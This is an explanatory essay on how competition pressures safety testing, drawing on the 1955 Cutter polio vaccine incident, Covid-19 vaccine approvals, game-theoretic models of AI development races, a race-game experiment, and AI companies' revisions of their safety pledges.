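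Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from one of the five, Cutter Laboratories in California. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 cases of polio, most of them mild, paralyzed about 200 people and killed 10. Many of the victims were unvaccinated people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

The government had excellent evidence that Salk's vaccine worked but much less evidence that every factory could make it safely. Manufacturers killed the virus with formaldehyde, which could fail to reach virus shielded by clumps of cell debris. Before the field trial, each manufacturer had to produce 11 consecutive batches with no detectable live virus, and three laboratories tested the vaccine. The licensing rules dropped the consecutive-batch requirement and relied mostly on the companies' own tests.

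Cutter had found live virus in about a third of its batches, which it threw away and did not have to report to the government. A company that fails so often has probably not mastered the process, and testing a small sample can miss traces of live virus in a batch that seems safe. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also seen monkeys become paralyzed after receiving samples of Cutter's vaccine. She told her superiors, but the warning never reached the committee.

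In April, the committee needed the factories' records of failed batches, which the companies could have supplied within days. More time discussing the papers it already had would not have helped. The government stopped the whole vaccination program in early May, inspected the manufacturers and tightened the tests. Vaccination began again within weeks, which suggests that the delay could have been short if officials had made these checks first.

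There were strong reasons to hurry. Polio spread mainly in summer, and in 1952, the worst year, it had paralyzed about 21,000 Americans. Competition between the manufacturers seems to have mattered little to the timing, since parents would have wanted the vaccine just as urgently from a single company. The Cutter incident is therefore better evidence about hasty approval in an emergency than about competitive pressure.

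### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

In 2020, vaccine makers faced both an emergency and a race. Covid-19 was killing thousands of people a day worldwide, companies were competing for orders, and governments wanted to be first, both to secure supplies and for prestige. The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May and had spent more than $10 billion on it by the end of the year.

Developers normally test a vaccine in a few dozen people, then in hundreds, then in thousands, and build most of their manufacturing capacity once they expect it to succeed. They work in this order partly to protect volunteers and partly to save money, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed kept the large trials and paid companies to do much of the other work at the same time. They combined early trial stages, prepared the large trials while the small ones were still running, and manufactured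 millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Suppose a vaccine's small trials take six months, its large trial takes a year, and building a factory takes another year. These steps take 30 months if done one after another. If the company starts building the factory when the small trials begin, the vaccine is ready in 18 months, and regulators see the same trial results. If the factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 30% chance of success, the expected waste is $350 million. That is a lot for one company but very little compared with the cost of another year of a pandemic.

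"Manufacturing at risk" means making doses before the trial shows whether the vaccine works. The risk is financial, because the company throws the doses away if the trial fails. Early manufacturing does not by itself make an approval careful, since the charity behind the Salk vaccine took the same risk before that vaccine's hasty approval in 1955. The doses still have to be safe, and someone has to be willing to discard them.

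Moderna began its large trial on 27 July with about 30,000 volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech began theirs the same day and eventually enrolled about 44,000. In each trial, half the volunteers received a placebo, and the researchers waited until enough people had caught Covid-19 to compare the two groups. In Pfizer's final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had become ill, compared with eight in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or about 95%.

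The trial produced an answer quickly because the disease was so common. If infections had been a tenth as frequent, it would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect as many cases. Years of earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA vaccines had also prepared the companies to design a vaccine within days.

Even these trials were too small to reveal every danger. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 7,000. In April 2021, US officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among nearly seven million people who had received it. Monitoring after approval caught a problem that no practical trial would have found, while officials could still stop further injections.

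### Two protections in the autumn of 2020

That summer, President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine could be ready around the election on 3 November. On 8 September, nine competing companies promised not to seek approval until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

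The pledge gave each company some assurance that the others would not apply early with weaker evidence. The companies also shared a commercial reason for making it, since people might refuse a vaccine they thought politicians had rushed. In a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans said they would take a Covid-19 vaccine, down from 72% in May.

But the companies gave up very little. Their pledge set no minimum efficacy, length of follow-up, or penalty for breaking it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expected large trials and had said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. It is hard to tell whether the pledge restrained anyone, because a company that broke it would still have needed the FDA's permission.

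The FDA's rule called for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose, so at least half the participants had to have been observed for that long. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. Two months would also give some indication of whether protection faded almost immediately.

The rule made approval before the election practically impossible. The FDA sent it to the White House for clearance in September, and officials there held it up. Trump said the rule sounded political. On 6 October, the agency published the requirement anyway in the documents for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the formal guidance the same day.

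Pfizer had planned to first analyze the results after 32 cases of Covid-19. It dropped that analysis after discussions with the FDA, and there were 94 cases by the time it looked. It announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, reached the required two months of follow-up later that month and applied for authorization on 20 November. The follow-up rule therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days after the announcement, and probably less, because Pfizer also had to finish assembling its safety and manufacturing data.

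More than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 on each of those days. But the first doses were scarce, so approval 11 days earlier would have prevented only a small share of those deaths. The rule was probably worth the delay, because it gave regulators a much better chance of finding a common and serious side effect before millions of healthy people took the vaccine.

The FDA came under pressure again in December, after Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine first. The White House chief of staff reportedly told the FDA's head, Stephen Hahn, to authorize it by the end of 11 December or resign. Hahn disputed that account, and the FDA authorized the vaccine that evening. By then, its scientists had reviewed the trial and its advisers had voted in favor, so hurrying could save hours but was too late to cut short the review of the main evidence.

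### Russia approves first and tests later

Russia registered its Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, on 11 August 2020, before the large trial had begun. Its developers at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had tested it on 76 volunteers. Those tests could show whether people produced antibodies and had immediate reactions, but not whether the vaccine prevented disease. President Putin announced the approval himself, and the vaccine was named after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space.

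Sputnik V seems to have worked well. Its developers reported in The Lancet in February 2021 that 16 of about 15,000 vaccinated people had caught Covid-19, compared with 62 of about 4,900 who received a placebo, for an efficacy of 91.6%. Outside scientists pointed out inconsistencies in the figures, and the developers did not release the raw data. But a nationwide study in Hungary estimated that the vaccine was about 86% effective against infection, similar to its estimate for Pfizer's.

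Sputnik V's good result does not show that the decision was sound, because Russian officials could not have known in August 2020 whether it would turn out like Pfizer's vaccine or like CureVac's. CureVac's vaccine had looked promising in small trials but reached only 48% efficacy in its large one. Merck abandoned both of its candidates after weak early results.

Russia's four-month lead in registration also saved it little time, though it did bring publicity. Moscow opened its mass vaccination program on 5 December, three days before Britain began its own with a vaccine that had completed a large trial. Russia had vaccinated some people at high risk before then, but factories could not yet make enough doses for everyone else.

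The early approval of Sputnik V may also have reduced public trust. In early 2021, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that about six in ten Russians were unwilling to take the vaccine. Distrust of the government had many other causes, so the early approval probably explains only part of this reluctance.

Foreign regulators worried most about how Sputnik V was produced, which was also the problem with Cutter's polio vaccine. Brazil's regulator refused imports in April 2021, citing signs that the harmless virus that carries the vaccine into cells could still multiply in some batches. The developers denied this. The World Health Organization suspended its review after inspectors found problems at a Russian factory, and it never authorized the vaccine.

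### What the careful cases had in common

Operation Warp Speed saved time by spending money and overlapping tasks, while Russia saved time by approving its vaccine before the trial that could have changed the decision. One way to judge an accelerated schedule is by whether the decision-maker will still see every result that could lead to a refusal before deciding.

The American program also backed six vaccines at once. Like Zap, which had several possible partners, it could let one candidate fail and still have others, which made it easier to insist on good evidence. Any organization with enough money can back several options without a regulator. It can also share information closely without one, which costs even less.

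Spending early can also make it harder to say no. A manager who has filled a warehouse with doses has a strong reason to believe they work. In 2020, the people who reviewed the trials did not lose money if a vaccine failed, and the government had agreed to absorb much of the loss. Boeing, by contrast, had given itself a financial reason to avoid simulator training by promising Southwest a discount if the Federal Aviation Administration required it. Parallel work is therefore much safer when an independent body makes the final decision. The FDA could do so because it had the legal power to refuse approval. The nine companies' pledge could not have replaced that power, a limitation that also matters for agreements among AI developers.

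The FDA could name a standard in advance because scientists knew how to test a vaccine. They agreed on what counted as a case of Covid-19, a placebo group showed what would have happened without the vaccine, and infections were common enough for trials to produce an answer within months. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a new AI model will behave safely for years in situations its developers have not imagined. A developer can still prepare safeguards while training continues, or pay for several approaches at once. But it cannot copy the two-month rule without knowing which harms to count and how soon they would appear.

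Even a good test of one version of a product can be poor evidence about another, as happened with Cutter's vaccine. Francis had shown that carefully made vaccine protected children, and officials treated this as evidence about vaccine that other factories would make under looser rules. Checking the version that people will receive takes extra time, but after the Cutter incident it took only weeks.

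## Why would rivals who all prefer caution still hurry?

Two firms can both skip testing even though both want to finish it and neither has misjudged anything. In the testing example, a month of testing cuts expected harm from 10 units to 2, but the delay loses the firm 3. Suppose the firm bears all of the harm and has a rival in the same position. Each earns 20 before subtracting losses from harm and delay, and if only one of them tests, 7 units of sales move to the one that releases first. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff, and the second is the rival's.

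| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 15, 15 | 8, 17 |
| Firm releases now | 17, 8 | 10, 10 |

If the rival tests, the firm gets 17 by releasing and 15 by testing. If the rival releases, the firm gets 10 by releasing and 8 by testing. Releasing is better by 2 either way, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore release and get 10, although each would have gotten 15 if both had tested.

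Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other. Two mathematicians at the research organization RAND devised the game in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). A promise to test would not solve the problem, because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

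The dilemma arises only if more than 5 units of sales are at stake, because a firm that rushes gives up the 5 units it would gain from testing if it had no rival. If only 4 units moved to the faster firm, both firms would test without any agreement.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more stable. Four concern the payoffs in a table like this one: mutual caution has a high payoff, mutual haste has a low one, a cautious party loses little if the other rushes, and a party that rushes alone gains little. The fifth is trust that the other side will cooperate. Trust matters when the danger is shared, but not in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where a firm still earns more by releasing even if it is certain its rival will test.

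### When one side's haste endangers both

Abraham and colleagues model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Each country chooses to be careful or to hurry. The first to succeed receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. A careful country has a chance $x$, below one half, of beating a hurried one. If either country hurries, both lose $c$, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

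When the other country is careful, hurrying raises a country's expected prize by $(0.5 - x)(A - B)$. It therefore pays to hurry if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

With $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.25$, the gain from hurrying is 20. If the shared loss is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared loss is 30, a country does best by being careful as long as the other is careful too. But if the other is already hurrying, the 30 is lost anyway, so the country does best to hurry too. It is therefore stable for both to be careful, which is worth 60 to each, or for both to hurry, which is worth 30 to each.

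This second kind of game is often called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either will settle for a rabbit if he thinks the other is about to leave. Neither side wants to cheat, so an agreement needs less enforcement than in a prisoner's dilemma. But each side has to be able to check that the other is keeping to it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when the game changes. Let $W$ be the value of winning, $D$ the size of the loss in a disaster, and $q$ the chance that whoever builds the AI causes one. If nobody builds it, both sides get zero. A side whose rival has paused then expects $(1-q)W - qD$ from building, which is negative when

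$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50% chance of disaster. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. So a fairly small chance of disaster can be enough to turn the race into a stag hunt.

The algebra is right, but each side applies it to its own estimates. If the threshold is 10%, a side that thinks the risk is 2% still prefers to build, even if the other side thinks it is 20%. One commenter pointed out that leaders who expect the technology to save them from ageing may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold.

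Rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain caution, even in a prisoner's dilemma, by punishing each other for rushing. In a race, the punishment works only if another round is likely. Abraham and colleagues add small returns that the countries earn in every round before AGI arrives. For example, with the prizes above and a shared cost of 10, a round might give each country 5 when both are careful and 4 when both hurry, and give 6 to a country that hurries alone. If any hurrying leads both to hurry from then on, caution is stable under their formula only when the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 50%. Cooperation may therefore be hardest to maintain when the rivals believe AGI is near.

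### How much safety do racers give up?

Real developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random with every value from 0 to $m$ equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

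A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. When $e = 0$, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. To find that $s$, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

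- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/m$. Each extra win replaces a rival's victory, worth $s(1-e)$, with its own, worth $s$. The expected gain is $\varepsilon s e/m$.
- It would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which gives

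$$s = \frac{m}{ne},$$

with a maximum of 1. For $m = 1$, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The teams in the first two rows would all prefer more caution. Complete safety by every team would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5 with two teams, and from 0.04 to 0.2 with five. But a team that became safer alone would lose more from its lower chance of winning than it would gain from the added safety.

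Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. A larger $m$ makes the race safer because capability matters more than cutting corners. With $m = 2$, two teams choose complete safety even at full enmity. Nobody knows how to measure $m$ or $e$ in a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The directions of these effects are more useful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed.

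They also found that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so once others are racing, it may as well try to win. A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, by contrast, a firm's caution doesn't change what its rival prefers to do.

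### Can it be dangerous to know where rivals stand?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 1$, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $m = 2$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $m = 1$, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

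A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when these payoffs are equal, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most $\Delta/e$ without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

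This result depends partly on the assumption that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. When small leads are decisive, a close rival gains a lot by cutting corners, and public information is more dangerous than private information. When luck matters more, public information is safer, because teams that see a wide gap compete less and close rivals gain less from cutting corners. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, though real developers can hardly choose to know nothing about their own abilities.

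Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Openness has another benefit if rivals can respond to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. When a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can use information only to judge when cutting corners would benefit them. In a long race, firms can also use it to match each other's restraint. The argument for openness therefore seems stronger for AI development, which goes on for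 years, at least while no one expects to win outright within months.

### When safety research speeds up the race

Making a technology safer can lead rivals to use a more dangerous version of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a powerful new technology, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states.

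In one example, where enmity is fairly low, the leader and the laggard both avoid the most powerful version available to them while each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard still waits. Once safety research brings the risk per attempt below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can, and the chance that the whole race ends in disaster jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce it again.

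Drivers behave similarly when they go faster because they have better brakes. The exact thresholds come from numbers that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration, and the effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would take the risk anyway. The effect is not a reason to avoid safety research, but it means researchers cannot judge a safety improvement only by how much it would reduce risk if everyone behaved as before.

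Stafford and colleagues also found that a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If it is hostile and still has some chance, it may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, though it tends to wait if it is hopelessly behind or not very hostile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly contrasts a frontrunner, who can pause from a position of strength, with a laggard, who is tempted to cut corners.

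### A race without a finish line

All of these results weaken if being first is worth less. In Abraham and colleagues' example, raising the runner-up's prize from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from hurrying from 20 to 5. With a shared cost of 10, neither country would then want to rush while the other was careful. The prize could be this high if the runner-up can cheaply copy the leader. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second might even be better.

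There may also be no single moment when anyone wins. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that competition between the United States and China will be more like a marathon to spread AI through the economy than a sprint to AGI. A month's delay matters much less in a marathon, although a country could still lose customers or influence each month it is behind.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

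Let $k$ be the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced side by side. If they keep pace with safety instead, profits grow at $gk$ and there is no risk. They are both at least as well off keeping pace when

$$\lambda \geq (1 - g)k,$$

where $\lambda$ summarizes the yearly risk of disaster from racing. If profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety advances at 60% of top speed, pacing becomes better for both at a risk of 4% a year.

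Even when both firms would be better off if both held back, each may still gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, even without a treaty or a regulator.

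This is one of the more hopeful results in the literature, but it holds only if firms know the risk, see each other's progress without much delay, and care about profits far enough in the future. A firm that thinks the danger is exaggerated will behave as if the risk were low. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, unlike in the example from Stafford and colleagues, partly because firms then give up less growth to keep pace with safety.

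### When safety sells

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety directly reduces a team's speed, so careful teams always fall behind. The vaccine makers in Operation Warp Speed avoided that trade-off by spending more money. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the race safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety.

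Customers may even prefer the careful firm. Suppose that in the opening example they can see which product has been tested, and that the 7 units of sales go to the tested one:

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 15, 15 | 22, 3 |
| Firm releases now | 3, 22 | 10, 10 |

Each firm now does better by testing, whatever its rival does, and competition makes the firms more careful. This happens only if customers recognize safety and care about it enough to wait.

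*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which several firms, such as travel agencies, build chatbots on one company's language model and lose money and reputation when the chatbots make mistakes. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. But competition also lowers their profits, so total spending on safety can still fall. The company that supplies the model may spend too little because it cannot charge for all the benefits its customers receive. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result is evidence about embarrassing or costly chatbot errors, not about disasters that a company might not survive.

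*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews models of other products in which firms selling similar goods compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than is worthwhile. But when consumers cannot see how safe a product is, firms tend to take too little care. Buyers can see when a chatbot gives a rude answer, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its developer had tested for a rare and dangerous failure.

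Legal liability can help in those cases because it makes a firm pay even if its customers never notice the danger. It works best when the firm would otherwise bear only part of the harm. Suppose each firm in the opening example bears 30% of it. Each then earns 16.4 if both test and 17 if both release immediately, so the firms no longer prefer caution, and an agreement between them would not help the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties.

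*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on a laboratory to hurry into impatience for future rewards, failure to account for danger to others, and competition with rivals. Removing the rivals would relieve only part of the pressure.

### When should governments slow a race?

Slowing a race can also do harm if the danger is small. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors imagine many developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Unsafe developers progress $r$ times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback with probability $p$. The model has three zones:

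- If $p < 1 - 1/r$, developers as a whole do better by being fast, and they are.
- If $p > 1 - 1/(3r)$, they do better by being safe, and copying success leads them there.
- In between, they would do better by being safe but end up being unsafe.

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, regulation improves the outcome only when the risk of a setback is between about 33% and about 78%. This calculation counts only what happens to the developers. If setbacks also hurt the public, regulation would be justified at much lower risks.

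A government would also have to know which zone it was in. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that punishing unsafe developers generally reduces unsafe behavior, but that strong punishment can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to make safety promises to each other, with penalties for those who break them. That avoids having to estimate the risk exactly, but the firms above that bear only 30% of the harm would have no reason to make the promise.

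### What people do in a race game

Very few experiments have tested these ideas directly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play in pairs as competing technology companies, and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

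A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. In a typical nine-round race, two players who were always safe would average 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 each in the 10% version, but only 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version.

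Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

The scoring may explain part of this. If both players otherwise played safe for nine rounds, one unsafe move would win the whole prize, with a 10% chance of a setback in the most dangerous version and about 7% in the 60% version. An unsafe move was therefore very tempting in both versions, and the difference in risk was small.

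Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, which fits the warnings about laggards. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because one version of the analysis only just reached statistical significance and a similar version did not.

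These patterns came from exploring the data after the main predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Because every participant had a rival, the results also cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. A version in which people developed the technology alone would be a useful comparison.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had AI language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so simulated players are probably a poor substitute for human ones.

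*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after a hypothetical sudden arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises were discussions rather than a controlled experiment, but they suggest that this belief can shorten deliberation whether or not it is true.

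## Has competition shortened safety work at AI companies?

Competition has led several AI companies to weaken their safety commitments, and one has said so openly. It has probably also shortened their testing, but the evidence for that is weaker. Much of it comes from staff and outside testers who spoke anonymously, and nobody can observe how the same company would have developed the same model without rivals.

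### Promises that depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that applied no matter what other companies did. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not prepare adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic hoped its rivals would copy the policy, and at first they did, so competing companies can evidently copy each other's precautions as well as their haste. OpenAI soon adopted a broadly similar framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, followed in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

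OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

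These conditions are fairly demanding, and the public announcement would give outsiders a chance to object. But if several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the most careless developer. The main constraint would be the promise not to raise the overall risk, and each company would judge for itself whether it was keeping that promise.

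Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It now promises to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
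- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. A model also counts as "highly capable" only if, roughly, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of its own progress.

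Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Developers in several of the race models gain most by cutting corners in this situation, so Anthropic's commitment is weakest when it is likely to be most tempted to cut them.

A company that promises to be careful if its rivals are gives them a reason to be careful too, which an unconditional promise does not. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information about its rivals to tell whether they are being careful.

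Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic's announcement (2026) said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also said the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards for future models on its own. For example, RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

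Other statements put more weight on rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

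However, Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen. Until then, it had met the policy's requirements without excessive burden. So Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome, not because it had recently fallen behind competitors by keeping it.

People disagree about whether this change to Anthropic's policy broke a commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires" a pause if safety measures fall behind. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz's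 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, and it announced the change openly. But rivals have little reason to rely on a company's promise if the company can withdraw it before it becomes hard to keep.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its April 2026 *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. When its staff decide whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, they may consider which models are already public. The company reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

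A single release often adds little risk when a similar model is already public, because someone who can get dangerous help from one company's model gains little from a second. But once both models are public, each company can cite the other's to justify its own safeguards, and neither has much reason to tighten them first.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. One of its seven reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

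Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is more of a problem for the claim about damage to the whole industry, which is a matter of opinion, than for the finding that the pledges changed, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions. A weaker pledge doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection. Anthropic still says it will maintain or improve its existing safeguards against the misuse of its models to make biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

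### A release that waited

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior members of its safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

According to a 2025 profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, Anthropic's testers worked with outside biosecurity experts to assess how dangerous a model was before its release. The testers offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei told them that they would not do a good job that way and should take the time to test the model properly. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it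 a little late.

Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. He still chose it, partly because the test could change what the company did with the model. Under Anthropic's existing policy, if the model proved too dangerous, the company would have had to strengthen its safeguards or, in the meantime, weaken the model, block some of its answers or hold it back.

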